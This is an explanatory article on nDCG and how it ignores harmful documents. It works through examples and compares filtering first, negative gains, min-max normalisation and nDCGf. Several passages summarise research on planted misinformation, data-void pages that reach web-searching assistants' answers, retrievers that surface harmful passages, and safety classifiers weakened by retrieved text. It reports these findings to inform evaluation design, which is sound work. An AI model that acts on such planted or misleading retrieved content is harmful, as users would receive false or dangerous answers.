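# nDCG and harmful documents: whether search and retrieval-augmented assistants need a metric that subtracts for harm

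## How nDCG scores a list of results, and what it does with a harmful document

Normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) scores a ranked list of search results from 0 to 1. A list scores 1 when the most useful documents come first, in the best possible order, and less when they appear lower down or are missing. Search engineers have used nDCG to compare ranking systems for more than twenty years, and developers of AI assistants that look things up before answering now use it too. *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues, 2026) calls it one of the most common metrics for assessing a ranking model.

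nDCG sums credit across a list, adding points for each useful document and nothing for a useless one. If assessors also give zero to harmful documents, a page recommending a dangerous dose of a common drug counts the same as an off-topic page. The four main proposals for dealing with this are to filter out harmful documents first and leave nDCG unchanged, to let them subtract from the score, to score help and harm separately, or to evaluate what the assistant does with the list. Choosing among them requires a fairly exact understanding of what nDCG computes.

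### Labels and the judged pool

A search system compares a query with the documents in a collection and returns a list sorted by how well each document seems to match. To evaluate that order, researchers build a test collection: a fixed set of documents, a set of queries, and labels that record how relevant a document is to a query. *Cumulated Gain-Based Evaluation of IR Techniques* (Järvelin and Kekäläinen, 2002), the article researchers usually cite for nDCG, used labels from six master's students who had sorted documents into four levels. An irrelevant document (label 0) contains no information about the topic. A marginally relevant one (1) only points to the topic, a fairly relevant one (2) adds information but leaves gaps, and a highly relevant one (3) discusses the themes exhaustively. These levels describe how well a document covers the topic, but not whether it is true or safe to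 act on.

The collection behind those judgments, from a 1998 round of the US-run Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), held about 528,000 documents, too many to label in full. Assessors therefore label a small part of the collection for each query, mostly documents that some system has already ranked highly. This part is the judged pool, and every other document is unjudged. A common convention gives unjudged documents a zero as well, so a zero can mean either that an assessor judged a document worthless or that nobody judged it. In *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*, Burges, Shaked and colleagues (2005) used data from a commercial web search engine in which only about 1% of the test documents had a label. They rated the rest 0, while noting that some of them might be highly relevant.

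Language models now do some of the labelling. *NormasTCU* (2026), which tested them on a Brazilian Portuguese collection, found that they are biased towards labelling documents as relevant. It concluded that their labels may still be usable for comparing systems by nDCG over the top ten results, but not by simpler measures such as the share of those ten that is relevant. A bias that raises every system's score equally doesn't change their order, but the error matters more when the page that wrongly gets points is harmful.

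nDCG can also score the results given to a retrieval-augmented assistant, a language model that answers from retrieved documents. In the basic design that Ferrazzi and colleagues describe, a retriever selects passages from a knowledge base and passes them to the language model with the user's question. More elaborate designs add a reranker, which sorts the passages again before the model receives them. Ferrazzi and colleagues score the retrieved passages by nDCG@10, where the number after the @ is the cutoff *k*, the number of top results that count. *CAR* (2026), a reranking method for such assistants, passes the top five documents to the model and uses nDCG@5, on the grounds that the evidence at the top has the most influence on the answer. The reader of the list is now often a language model, which may be misled by pages that a person would skip.

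### From labels to a score

Järvelin and Kekäläinen start from two observations. Highly relevant documents are worth more to a searcher than marginally relevant ones, and a document further down the list is worth less because the searcher is less likely to reach it. They build the score from these observations in four steps.

First, each document's label determines its gain, the number of points the document adds. In the simplest version, the gain is the label itself. The article's example is a list whose first ten documents have gains of 3, 2, 3, 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 0. The cumulated gain is the running total of these numbers, which is 3 at rank one, 5 at rank two, 8 at rank three and 16 at rank ten.

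The second step is the discount, which reduces a document's gain more the lower it ranks. Järvelin and Kekäläinen divide each gain by the logarithm of the document's rank. They consider dividing by the rank itself too steep, because some users do keep reading further down the list. With base-2 logarithms, the total gain over the first ten results drops from 16 to 9.61.

A total of 9.61 is hard to interpret without knowing the highest total possible for the query. The third step is therefore to work out the ideal ordering, with all the documents labelled 3 first, then those labelled 2, and so on. This ordering includes every document known to be relevant to the query, even those the system failed to return. In the example, the ideal list has gains of 3, 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 and a discounted total of 11.83. The fourth step is to divide 9.61 by 11.83, which gives 0.81.

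Most current work uses a slightly different discount, with 1 added to the rank. Written out, with $g_i$ for the gain of the document at rank $i$, the score is

$$\mathrm{DCG@}k=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{g_i}{\log_2(i+1)},\qquad \mathrm{nDCG@}k=\frac{\mathrm{DCG@}k}{\mathrm{IDCG@}k}$$

where IDCG@*k* is the same sum for the ideal ordering. The first result counts in full, the second at 0.63 of its gain, the third at half, the tenth at 0.29. *CAR* uses exactly this formula. *A Theoretical Analysis of NDCG Type Ranking Measures* (2013) calls this discount the standard one and points out that the base of the logarithm makes no difference, because it cancels in the division. In the 2002 version the base did matter. Järvelin and Kekäläinen applied no discount above the rank equal to the base, so that base 10 stood for a patient searcher and base 2 for an impatient one.

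*Predicting Relevance based on Assessor Disagreement* (2015) lists the two usual options for the gain of a document with label $l$, which are the label itself and the exponential gain $2^{l}-1$. The exponential form turns labels of 1, 2 and 3 into gains of 1, 3 and 7, so it gives excellent documents much more weight. Burges and colleagues used it with labels up to 5, so an "excellent match" was worth 31 points, while a "poor match", their lowest label, was still worth 1.

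### Four documents

Suppose a query has four documents. A is very useful and has a gain of 3, and B is fairly useful and has a gain of 2. N neither helps nor harms, so its gain is 0. H is harmful, but the assessors have only the ordinary scale, so they give it 0 too. The cutoff is 3, and each document's gain is simply its label.

The best list begins with A and then B. Its discounted sum is 3 + (2 × 0.63) = 4.26, which is the ideal sum for this query. If a document with no gain comes first, A drops to second and B to third, and the sum falls to (3 × 0.63) + (2 × 0.5) = 2.89.

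| List, top result first | Discounted sum | nDCG@3 |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 4.26 | 1.00 |
| A, B, N | 4.26 | 1.00 |
| A, B, H | 4.26 | 1.00 |
| N, A, B | 2.89 | 0.68 |
| H, A, B | 2.89 | 0.68 |

Replacing N with H leaves nDCG unchanged for any discount, cutoff or list, as long as both documents have a gain of zero. A gain of zero stays zero under any discount, and neither document adds anything to the ideal sum. The score of 0.68 becomes 0.67 with exponential gains and 0.85 with the original 2002 discount in base 2, but in each case it is the same for N and H.

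The score drops from 1.00 to 0.68 because a worthless document takes a place that a useful one could have had. The same thing happens in Järvelin and Kekäläinen's ten-document example. The two zeros at ranks four and five leave the running total at 8 while the ideal total rises from 9 to 13, so the undiscounted ratio falls from 0.89 to 0.62. Burges and colleagues also say that their zero-rated documents "will still reduce the NDCG by displacing labeled documents".

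nDCG penalises a bad document only for the place it takes in the list, not for what it contains. Textbook accounts often say more simply that nDCG does not penalise bad documents. They usually compare a list with labels 1, 1, 1 to a list with labels 1, 1, 1, 0, both of which get a perfect score. That is right when the bad document is below everything useful. If the same document is at the top, with labels 0, 1, 1, 1, the score at a cutoff of four falls to 0.73.

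A harmful page lowers nDCG when it pushes relevant pages down, which is part of what people want from a penalty. A developer who tunes a ranker to raise nDCG therefore has a reason to move H below A and B. Once it is there, H can stay in third place, where users still see it, without lowering the score. A system that returns A, B, H scores 1.00 on nDCG@3, while one that returns A, N, B scores 0.94. Anyone choosing by nDCG@3 would pick the system that shows the harmful page over the one that ranks a harmless page slightly too high.

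In retrieval-augmented assistants, the useful documents usually fill only a few places in the list of results. In the four test sets that Ferrazzi and colleagues use, the average number of relevant documents per query ranges from 1.2 to 2.6. A retriever that ranks these first gets a perfect nDCG@10 whatever fills the remaining places, which average more than seven out of ten. A model that receives all ten passages also receives whatever is in those places.

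A list of three harmful documents scores 0, and so does a list of three neutral documents or an empty list. If the judged pool contains nothing useful for a query, the ideal sum is zero and nDCG is undefined. These gaps are a problem for safety work because they include the queries for which it is best to show nothing.

### Zero was a choice

A metric for ranked lists can penalize bad results, and an older one did. The satisfaction–frustration–total measure, which Myaeng and Korfhage published in 1990, has one component for the relevant documents in a list (satisfaction), one for the irrelevant documents (frustration), and a weighted combination of the two (total). Järvelin and Kekäläinen consider it "a strong feature" that the measure allows "punishing" a technique for retrieving irrelevant documents while rewarding it for relevant ones. They object that the measure has no discount for rank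 and assumes that all the systems being compared return the same documents in different orders, which is unrealistic for a large collection.

They fixed both of those faults in nDCG but left out the penalty, without explaining why. One plausible reason is that dividing by the ideal score works well when nothing is subtracted. Ferrazzi and colleagues derive the range from 0 to 1 from the fact that the sum never goes below zero, and the documentation for the *nDCG metric* in Keras, a machine-learning library, describes relevance labels as non-negative numbers. The older measure's frustration penalty was for irrelevance, though, so it would be a stretch to call it a forgotten safety metric. A blank page is completely irrelevant, so the measure as Järvelin and Kekäläinen describe it gives no clear reason to penalize H more than N.

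They acknowledge that little supports any particular set of gains, and they call justifying different values for different degrees of relevance "inherently quite arbitrary". An assessor can often tell that one document is more relevant than another, but not by how much. Treating all relevant documents as equal is also arbitrary and, in their view, harder to defend. They suggest trying several weightings to see whether the conclusion changes.

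The choice of weights did affect the results in their own test of five systems on 20 queries. With flat weights, where every relevant document is worth 1 point, the two best systems had nearly equal average nDCG, at 0.335 and 0.331, and no difference among the five was statistically significant. With steep weights of 1, 10 and 100, the gap between those two widened to 0.279 against 0.247, a different system came last, and one difference became statistically significant. The sample is small, as they acknowledge. But all the weightings they tried kept the bottom label at 0 and varied only the upper levels. If the choice between a gain of 10 and a gain of 100 has to be justified by the situation in which people search, so does the decision to rule out gains below zero.

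They also concede that nDCG and its predecessors treat relevance as a single dimension although it has several, and they think handling more than one may be worth the extra complexity. Harm is a good candidate for such a dimension, particularly since documents that people call "bad" are bad in quite different ways.

### Misleading, dangerous and distracting documents

A misleading document is on topic but supports a wrong answer, such as a detailed, well-written page saying that a herbal remedy cures an infection, retrieved for someone who asks whether it does. Such pages are hard to filter out because they look like evidence. *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested ways for a language model to assess retrieved passages before answering, with two kinds of unwanted passage mixed into the real evidence. Passages belonging to other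 questions were easy to separate, and assessment raised the share of real evidence among the selected documents from under half to about three quarters. Passages written to assert a plausible wrong answer were harder to separate, although assessment still improved the answers.

Human assessors with a purely topical scale face the same problem, because the scale leads them to grade harmful pages too highly. A page that discusses the herbal remedy exhaustively fits the 2002 description of a highly relevant document, whatever it concludes. The TREC rule that Järvelin and Kekäläinen criticise was even looser, since one sentence pertaining to the request was enough to make a document relevant. Giving H a zero in the example above was therefore a generous assumption. If an assessor goes by topic and gives H a 3, the ideal list includes H and its discounted sum rises to 5.89. The list H, A, B then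 scores a perfect 1.00, while the score for A, B, which leaves out the harmful page, falls to 0.72.

A distracting document is related to the question but does not contain the answer, and it leads a language model to answer anyway. *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs* (2025) cites earlier findings that random passages leave the quality of answers unchanged, while related passages without the answer lower it. *MUDDLE* (2026), a benchmark that separates the two kinds of noise, cites the same line of research for the odd result that some off-topic documents even help. A distracting page may be accurate and written in good faith. A human reader loses a few seconds and moves on, so a person would label it N, though it may not be neutral for a language model.

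A dangerous document is one that would help someone do serious harm, or that the system should not show to this particular user. It may be accurate. *Exploiting Instruction-Following Retrievers for Malicious Information Retrieval* (BehnamGhader, Meade and Reddy, 2025) studies requests that are themselves harmful, where the risk is that the retriever finds what the user asked for. Most earlier work on retriever safety concerned attackers who plant misinformation so that innocent questions get wrong answers.

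For a harmful request, the dangerous document is the most relevant one in the collection. BehnamGhader and colleagues took 520 harmful requests, had a language model without safety training write a matching passage for each, and mixed these into a large set of Wikipedia passages. Four of the six retrievers they tested ranked the matching passage first for more than half of the requests, and the best did so for 61%. The rates could be lower on real web pages, because a language model wrote the passages and retrievers may favour such text. Retrievers that did better on ordinary trivia and search questions also tended to do better on the harmful requests, but the correlation was loose. The best retriever on the ordinary questions came third on the harmful ones.

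Scoring these results by relevance labels would reward the unsafe retriever. Each request has a single matching passage, so a retriever that ranks it first gets an nDCG of 1.00 and one that withholds it gets 0. This is worse than scoring N and H the same, because any harmless page ranked above the dangerous document now lowers the score. BehnamGhader and colleagues avoid the problem by treating higher accuracy as better on ordinary questions and lower accuracy as better on harmful requests. That works in a test where the experimenters know beforehand which requests are harmful, but it doesn't help with an ordinary question whose results include both A and H.

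## The case for keeping nDCG and filtering harmful documents first

The simplest way to deal with harmful documents is to remove them before ranking starts. A classifier checks each candidate document, drops those it labels harmful and passes the rest to the ranker. Developers judge the classifier by how many harmful documents it misses and how many good ones it removes, and use nDCG only to evaluate the ranking of what is left. Carmel, Cohen and colleagues (2022) describe this as the usual arrangement in *IR Evaluation and Learning in the Presence of Forbidden Documents*, then propose a metric that scores filtering and ranking together. Their "forbidden" documents include some that nobody should see, such as spam, and some that only certain users should not see, such as adult content for children.

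Filtering harmful documents first preserves the meaning of nDCG, so a team can still compare its scores with published results. Nobody has to decide how many useful pages make up for one dangerous page, a number that would be even harder to justify than the gains Järvelin and Kekäläinen called arbitrary. A filter can also enforce an outright ban, which is needed for material that is illegal to show. A penalty cannot, because if H subtracts five points, a system that shows H along with enough good documents can still beat a system that shows neither.

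With separate error rates, a developer can also see whether to fix the classifier, because harmful pages are getting through, or the ranker, because useful pages are placed too low. A harmful page that gets past the filter still lowers nDCG if it ranks above a useful one.

This case depends on someone running the filter and reporting its errors. In TREC's web-search track from 2010 to 2014, assessors labelled between 1.6% and 5.7% of the judged pages as forbidden, but the official scoring program gave those pages a gain of zero. Carmel and colleagues point out that participants therefore had no incentive to filter.

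The score also depends on which documents the ideal list includes. Suppose the filter wrongly removes A, and the system returns B and then N. If the ideal list contains only the surviving documents, B is the best one available and the score is 1.00. If the ideal list still includes A, the score is 0.47. Only surviving documents should earn gain, but the ideal list should include every good document in the judged pool. Otherwise a filter can remove good pages without lowering nDCG.

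### Whether penalties for distraction will date

Dallaire (2025), in *Practical RAG Evaluation*, argues against building a penalty for distracting documents into a metric for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Such documents have misled models, but the effect "often declines" with recent ones. A fixed penalty would reflect the weaknesses of one generation of models and become outdated when those models do. Dallaire therefore leaves it out and suggests that teams whose models are more easily distracted report a separate figure, Harm@K. This is the share of the top *K* passages that get one of the two lowest grades on a five-point usefulness scale.

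The paper supports the filter-first view only in part, because it also rejects nDCG. It argues that a language model receives all the passages in one prompt, so a discount designed for people reading down a list doesn't fit, and it proposes a score that ignores order. Harm@K is also a poor measure of harm in the sense that matters here. It counts passages that are irrelevant or barely relevant, so A, B, N and A, B, H both score one third. If the grader grades by topic, H could get the top grade and not count at all.

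Dallaire calls the decline a hypothesis and leaves testing it to future work. Results from 2026 give it little support. In *MIRAGE*, Eletter, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had a language model plant factual errors in retrieved passages, then scored the accuracy of long answers based on them. With clean passages, GPT-4o-mini scored 85 out of 100 and the newer GPT-5-mini scored 83. When every passage contained errors, they scored 40 and 38, a drop of 45 points for each, though both models are small and no longer recent. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) tested harmless text that reads like an instruction and found that larger models can be more likely to follow it. Explicit reasoning helped some models and not others. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that reasoning models fail when their context contains distractors.

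Newer models may still get better at ignoring off-topic noise, which would leave less reason to penalise distracting documents. There would be almost as much reason to penalise misleading documents, because they look like evidence, and just as much to penalise dangerous ones, because an accurate page on how to do something terrible is exactly what the user asked for. Better models also don't help people who read the search results themselves.

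### What filters miss and what they remove

Some of the most relevant error rates come from work on cleaning training data, where classifiers judge whole web pages. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) used a GPT-4o prompt to sort pages into safe, toxic and "topical", meaning pages that discuss a harmful subject without promoting it. On 491 pages labelled by experts, the prompt caught 79% of the toxic pages, and 87% of the pages it flagged were toxic. They also trained a smaller model, HarmFormer, which caught 81%, with 88% of its flags correct. But the labels in that second test came from the GPT-4o prompt, so HarmFormer's agreement with human experts may be lower.

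Both did much worse on "ideological harm", the category that includes health disinformation and conspiracy theories, and each caught only 57% of it. This category is the closest to misleading documents, and a filter that misses 43% of it is a weak basis for ignoring harm in the metric. HarmFormer's false alarms were mostly pages that report on something harmful, such as news stories quoting hateful statements. A page that quotes the claim about the herbal remedy to refute it might also be wrongly flagged, and it may be the most useful page for that query.

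Filters can do much better when the subject is narrow. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) tested 21 language models on Reddit posts about cancer, and the two it selected each caught 98% of the misinformation in 390 posts that people had labelled. Their F1 scores, which combine misses and false alarms, were about 0.89, which implies that nearly one in five of the posts they flagged was not misinformation. General-purpose safety classifiers are no substitute for a specialised filter like this. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), the classifier ShieldGemma-27B flagged as unsafe only 6% of English prompts asking for misinformation and none of those in Igbo. Those were prompts rather than documents, but a classifier that misses requests for false stories seems unlikely to flag the stories themselves.

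Dangerous documents are also hard to filter because the danger often depends on the request. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, found that encyclopedia passages about famous malware could help answer a request for instructions to build malware. The same passages are fine for a history student. A filter that labels each page once, in advance, will be wrong for one of these users.

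Having classifiers judge the request and the documents together, the obvious remedy, makes them less reliable. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) gave five safety classifiers thousands of harmful requests, with and without harmless Wikipedia passages attached. The passages changed the verdict in about 11% of cases, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. Even a single passage had a marked effect. More reasoning effort and a prompt that explained the situation helped only slightly.

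Eletter and colleagues instead filter by checking the retrieved passages against each other. Their system splits the passages into sentences, identifies which sentences from different sources support or contradict each other, and drops the inconsistent ones. If too many contradictions remain, or the remaining sentences come from too few websites, it discards the whole set and the model answers from memory. The system let through 87% of clean sets, 49% of sets with errors in half the passages, and none with errors in every passage. On the sets with errors in half the passages, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 54 to 83. This is a strong result for filtering, but the system also discards about one clean set in eight. Discarding a set leaves no list to rank, so nDCG is 0 for any query that had a good document.

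### How many harmful pages reach the top ten

A retriever might find 100 candidate pages for a query, 4 of them harmful. That share is close to the 4.1% of pages in Common Crawl, a large public copy of the web, that Mendu and colleagues' prompt labelled toxic. A filter that misses 19% of harmful pages, as HarmFormer did, would let through an average of 0.76 harmful pages. If it removes no good pages, an average of 96.76 pages remain, and a ranker that ignores harm will put an average of 10 × 0.76 / 96.76 = 0.08 harmful pages in the top ten.

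| Harmful pages among 100 candidates | Share the filter misses | Harmful pages left | Harmful pages in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | no filter | 4 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 19% | 0.76 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 43% | 1.72 | 0.18 |
| 40 | 19% | 7.6 | 1.12 |
| 40 | 43% | 17.2 | 2.23 |

With 4 harmful candidates, the better filter reduces exposure from one harmful page every two or three queries to one every thirteen. At the miss rate for ideological harm, users see one harmful page every six queries. These figures assume the surviving harmful pages are spread evenly through the ranking, which is optimistic for misleading pages, since they are on topic and a ranker may well put them near the top. If all the surviving pages reach the top ten, the average in the third row is 1.72 instead of 0.18. The filter's miss rate is the same in both cases, so a developer who looks only at that rate can't tell how often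 users see the harmful pages it missed.

The share of harmful candidates matters even more than the miss rate. The 4% figure is an average over a whole crawl, and more than half of the harmful content it counts is sexual, so it poorly predicts the share for any particular query. If 40 of a query's 100 candidates are harmful, even the better filter leaves more than one harmful page in the top ten on average.

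### When a harmful page costs nothing

Once a harmful page has passed the filter, nDCG penalizes it only for taking a place that a good page could have had, so the penalty depends on how many good pages exist. Suppose a list has five good pages followed by five harmful ones, and each good page has a gain of 1. If the judged pool contains ten good pages, the list's nDCG@10 is 0.65. If the pool contains only those five good pages, the same list scores 1.00.

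If the pool has no good pages, many programs record an nDCG of zero whatever the list contains. Displacing good pages with harmful ones therefore lowers the score most when good pages are plentiful, but a competent ranker would be unlikely to show harmful pages in that case.

Queries with no good document can be common. Carmel and colleagues collected 61,000 answers to 29,700 questions about products on a shopping site. Annotators marked 25% of the answers as forbidden, and 16.8% of the questions had no acceptable answer. Some of these answers were merely useless, such as "I don't know", so the figures overstate the harm. But for about one question in six, nDCG can't distinguish a system that shows every bad answer from one that shows nothing.

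### Data voids

A data void is a query for which little reliable material exists. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a parent asking whether a supplement is safe for a child. The supplement is a hoax with an invented name, so the only pages that mention it come from its sellers. Voids also form around breaking news and terms that reliable writers have stopped using.

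Every weakness of the filter-first approach is worse in a data void. Harmful pages can make up much of the candidate list, as in the last two rows of the table, and there are few good pages for them to displace. The filter also has less evidence to use, because the claim may not have been refuted yet. Cross-checking sources helps if they disagree or all come from one website, but Eletter and colleagues acknowledge that misinformation repeated across several sources may look trustworthy.

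Data voids seem to be rare, but more common than Google's warnings suggest. Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, ran 1.4 million queries through Google in three rounds between October 2023 and September 2024. They trained a model to recognise result pages dominated by unreliable sites, and it flagged 0.44% to 1.16% of the pages. That was 29 to 58 times as many as Google had marked with its low-quality warning. The warnings disappeared in August 2024, although the average quality of the results had barely changed. The queries came from social media posts urging people to search for something, so the share of voids among ordinary searches could well be lower.

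Assistants that search the web run into the same data voids. Guerra and colleagues found that a single planted page on a data-void topic appeared in 31% of assistants' answers. Only 27% of the answers that used or cited the planted content included a warning.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, report a milder result for real propaganda. They asked four chatbots questions based on known Kremlin disinformation and collected 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported the false claim, and 8% cited the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites. Nearly all of those citations came in response to narrow questions that mainstream outlets had not covered. The study used just 13 different prompts, but it suggests the risk is concentrated in a minority of queries. An average nDCG over a typical set of test queries would barely reflect that risk,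 even if nDCG did count harm.

### Where filtering first is enough

Filtering first works well for closed, vetted collections. In a hospital's treatment guidelines or a company's manuals, someone has approved each document, few outsiders can add pages, and staff can check what the filter removes. Filtering by access rules is easier still, because a classified document can carry an exact label listing who may read it. If the collection contains almost nothing harmful, a metric that subtracts for harm would rarely subtract anything, and staying comparable with published scores matters more.

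Even a good collection can return harmful answers. An and colleagues searched Wikipedia for more than 5,000 harmful questions, and 5.3% of the retrieved sets contained a harmful answer. Most of the models they tested also gave more unsafe answers with retrieved passages than without, even when the passages were safe. Filtering documents can't prevent unsafe answers when the passages are already safe, and a retrieval metric wouldn't detect them.

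Filtering first suits the open web much less well, because anyone can publish there, including people who want to get past the filter, and because the data voids are there. Even sources that are already well known get through. In *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) put 300 queries about the war in Ukraine to four popular chatbots, and 18% of the answers cited sources attributed to the Russian state, many of them under EU sanctions. The report recommends that providers blacklist such sources. A list of banned websites would stop citations of the state broadcaster RT's own site, but not of an Azerbaijani site that had reposted an RT article. ChatGPT cited that repost in answers to prompts in three languages.

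## Letting harmful documents subtract: the signed versions of nDCG

If some harmful pages will always get past a filter, the ranking score can at least fall when one reaches the results. The simplest way is to give harmful documents a negative gain and add up the discounted gains as before. Järvelin and Kekäläinen left penalties out of nDCG in 2002 but later took part in an attempt to add them. *Intuition-supporting visualization of user's performance based on explicit negative higher-order relevance* (Keskustalo, Järvelin and colleagues, 2008) extended the discounted sum to negative gains and tried it in a laboratory experiment. The curve of the running total shows, from the user's point of view, whether a search is heading towards success or failure.

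Suppose H has a gain of −3, while A, B and N keep their gains of 3, 2 and 0. The running total for the list A, B, H is 3.00 after the first result, 4.26 after the second and 2.76 after the third. If H's gain were zero, the total would stay at 4.26. For H, A, B the total starts at −3.00 and rises to −1.11 and then −0.11, so the two good pages don't quite make up for the harmful one above them.

The list [A, N, B] has a total of 4.00 and now scores higher than [A, B, H], the reverse of their order under ordinary nDCG@3. Putting H first also still lowers the total by pushing A and B down a place. This accounts for 1.37 of the 4.37 points that separate [A, B] from [H, A, B], and H's own gain accounts for the other 3.

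Negative labels don't work well with the exponential gain, $2^{l}-1$. A label of 3 adds 7 points, but a label of −3 subtracts only 0.875, and no negative label can subtract more than 1. A developer who wants a larger penalty has to set its value directly. Carmel and colleagues do this in their experiments, where every other document's gain is its label.

### Why dividing by the ideal sum stops working

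Dividing the totals above by the ideal sum of 4.26 gives 0.65 for A, B, H and −0.03 for H, A, B. An empty list scores 0, so by these gains H, A, B is slightly worse than showing nothing. But the score has no fixed lower bound. A list with H alone scores −0.70. If the pool had a second neutral page in place of A, the ideal sum would be only 2 and the same list would score −1.50, although the user would see the same page.

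When there are no good documents, a worse ordering can score higher than a better one. Suppose the pool contains only N and H, the cutoff is 2 and the system returns both. The better order, N then H, has a discounted sum of −1.89. This is also the ideal sum, so the list scores 1.00. The worse order, with the harmful page first, has a sum of −3 and scores −3/−1.89, or 1.58. Data voids are especially prone to this problem.

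Lightrun's *ndcg_score fails for negative scores* reproduces a bug report about an extreme case in scikit-learn, a popular Python library for machine learning. The library returned an nDCG of 396.03 for five documents with labels between −0.89 and 0.56. The ideal sum for those labels is about −0.0015, so dividing the list's own sum of −0.59 by it gives a very large positive score for a mediocre list. Averaged with 999 other queries that each scored 0.50, this query would raise the mean to 0.90.

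*The Impact of Negative Relevance Judgments on NDCG* (Gienapp, Fröbe and colleagues, 2020) describes the general problem that nDCG has no fixed bounds once labels can be negative. Carmel and colleagues add that a metric's mean and variance over a set of queries are reliable only if the metric is bounded.

Adding a constant to every label so that none is negative can produce a plausible score, but it removes the penalty for harm. The person who reported the bug tried adding 1 and got 0.80. In the four-document example, adding 3 turns the gains into 6, 5, 3 and 0. H is back at zero, so the lists A, B, H and A, B both score 0.86. N now earns 3 points despite containing nothing useful, and a system has to add it to the results to reach 1.00.

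### What evaluation software does with negative labels

Much evaluation software avoids the problem by never subtracting. For example, the script that TREC (2010) wrote for its web-search track gave forbidden pages a gain of zero. Assessors could label such a page −2, but the 2013 version keeps only labels above 0 and treats every other page as unjudged.

Gienapp and colleagues object that this throws away valuable information, since spam becomes indistinguishable from unjudged pages. They suspect that software developers do it to keep scores between 0 and 1. The 2013 script has an option that gives extra weight to queries on which a system scores below a chosen baseline, but it computes both scores with negative labels removed, so harmful pages still carry no extra penalty.

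Negative labels also have no agreed meaning. The 2006 manual for trec_eval, TREC's general scoring program, lists −1 as the internal code for a document outside the judged pool and −2 for one in the pool that has no judgment (TREC, 2006). Most of the program's measures treat both as zero. TREC's 2007 legal track used −1 and −2 for documents that assessors had received but could not assess, for instance because they were more than 300 pages long. A program that treated those labels as gains would penalise a system for returning a long document. Anyone who applies a signed metric to an old test collection has to check what its negative labels mean.

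The trec_eval manual also includes a "utility" measure that does subtract. With the coefficients the manual lists, it adds 1 for each relevant document in the results and subtracts 1 for each non-relevant one, regardless of rank. N and H are both non-relevant, so the measure penalizes them equally, as the 1990 frustration score would.

In scikit-learn's source code, *sklearn.metrics.ndcg_score* now raises an error if any true label is below zero, a change announced in the documentation for version 1.2. The current documentation, however, only warns that the result may fall outside the range from 0 to 1. PyTorch-Ignite, another machine-learning library, by default counts a document as relevant only if its label is at least 1. An error is better than silently setting labels to zero, because the developer at least learns that the metric doesn't fit the data.

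Some new benchmarks for retrieval-augmented assistants follow the same conventions. *FRESCO* (2026) tests how rerankers handle conflicting evidence, but its nDCG gives each passage a gain of 1 if it belongs to the positive set and 0 otherwise, so a passage that contradicts the right answer affects the score no differently from an off-topic one. *FRESCO* also sets nDCG to 0 when a query has no positive passage.

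### Rescaling between the worst and the best ordering

Gienapp and colleagues propose min-max normalisation. Ordinary nDCG measures how far a list has come from zero towards the ideal sum. With negative gains, zero is no longer the lowest possible sum, so they measure the distance from the worst ordering instead:

$$\mathrm{nDCG}_{\min}@k=\frac{\mathrm{DCG}@k-W_k}{I_k-W_k}$$

Here $I_k$ is the ideal sum and $W_k$ is the sum with the lowest gains first. A commenter on the scikit-learn bug report suggested the same formula in June 2020, a few months before the paper appeared. The formula changed the score from 396.03 to 0.45.

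The worst ordering of the four documents is H, N, B, A, and its top three sum to −3 + 0 + (2 × 0.5) = −2. The list A, B, H therefore scores (2.76 + 2) / (4.26 + 2) = 0.76, and H, A, B scores 0.30. For the pool containing only N and H, the better order now gets the higher score, with N, H at 1 and H, N at 0.

Gienapp and colleagues found that min-max normalisation keeps the statistical power of nDCG and is more reliable and stable than setting negative labels to zero. A lower bound can be useful even without harmful documents, and *Joint Upper & Lower Bound Normalization for IR Evaluation* (2022) argues for including such a bound in both nDCG and another common ranking metric. For example, if a ranker has to order A, B and N, its ordinary nDCG@3 can't fall below 0.65, because even the worst order includes both good pages.

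Under min-max normalisation, however, adding the same number to every gain doesn't change the score of a full-length list, because the list's sum, the worst sum and the best sum all rise by the same amount. Gains of 6, 5, 3 and 0 give the list A, B, H the same 0.76 as gains of 3, 2, 0 and −3. The score reflects that H is the worst of the four documents, but not whether H is harmful or just less useful than the rest. That difference can affect the result only when a system can leave a place empty, because an empty place is worth exactly zero and a harmful document is worth less.

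### When a system can leave documents out

Search systems can usually leave documents out, and leaving out a harmful page is the best choice. Carmel and colleagues proved that when systems can do this, min-max normalised scores can again fall outside the range 0 to 1. Their counterexample has two documents, with gains of −1 and 2. Returning both gives a discounted sum of 0.26 in the worst order and 1.37 in the best. Returning only the good document gives a sum of 2, above the supposed maximum, and a normalised score of 1.57. Returning only the bad document scores −1.14, and returning nothing scores −0.24.

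The same thing happens in the four-document example. Showing H alone gives a sum of −3, lower than the −2 of the worst full ordering, which had to include B in third place. The min-max score for H alone is −0.16. If the pool contains a single document, the worst and best orderings are identical and the score is 0 whether or not the system shows the document, so a system gets no credit for withholding the only answer to a question when that answer is harmful.

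Carmel and colleagues' own metric, nDCGf, takes the worst and best sums over every list that the system could return, including shorter ones. The best list puts the good documents in order and omits the harmful ones. The worst list starts with the most harmful document and omits the good ones. If the sums of these lists are $I_{k,f}$ and $W_{k,f}$, the score is

$$\mathrm{nDCG}_f@k=\frac{\mathrm{DCG}@k-W_{k,f}}{I_{k,f}-W_{k,f}}$$

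In the example, the best sum is 4.26, from A and B, and the worst is −3, from H with or without N after it. The ranking A, B, H scores (2.76 + 3) / (4.26 + 3) = 0.79.

| List, top result first | Sum with H at −3 | nDCG@3 with H at 0 | Plain division | Min-max | nDCGf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 4.26 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A, N, B | 4.00 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| N, A, B | 2.89 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
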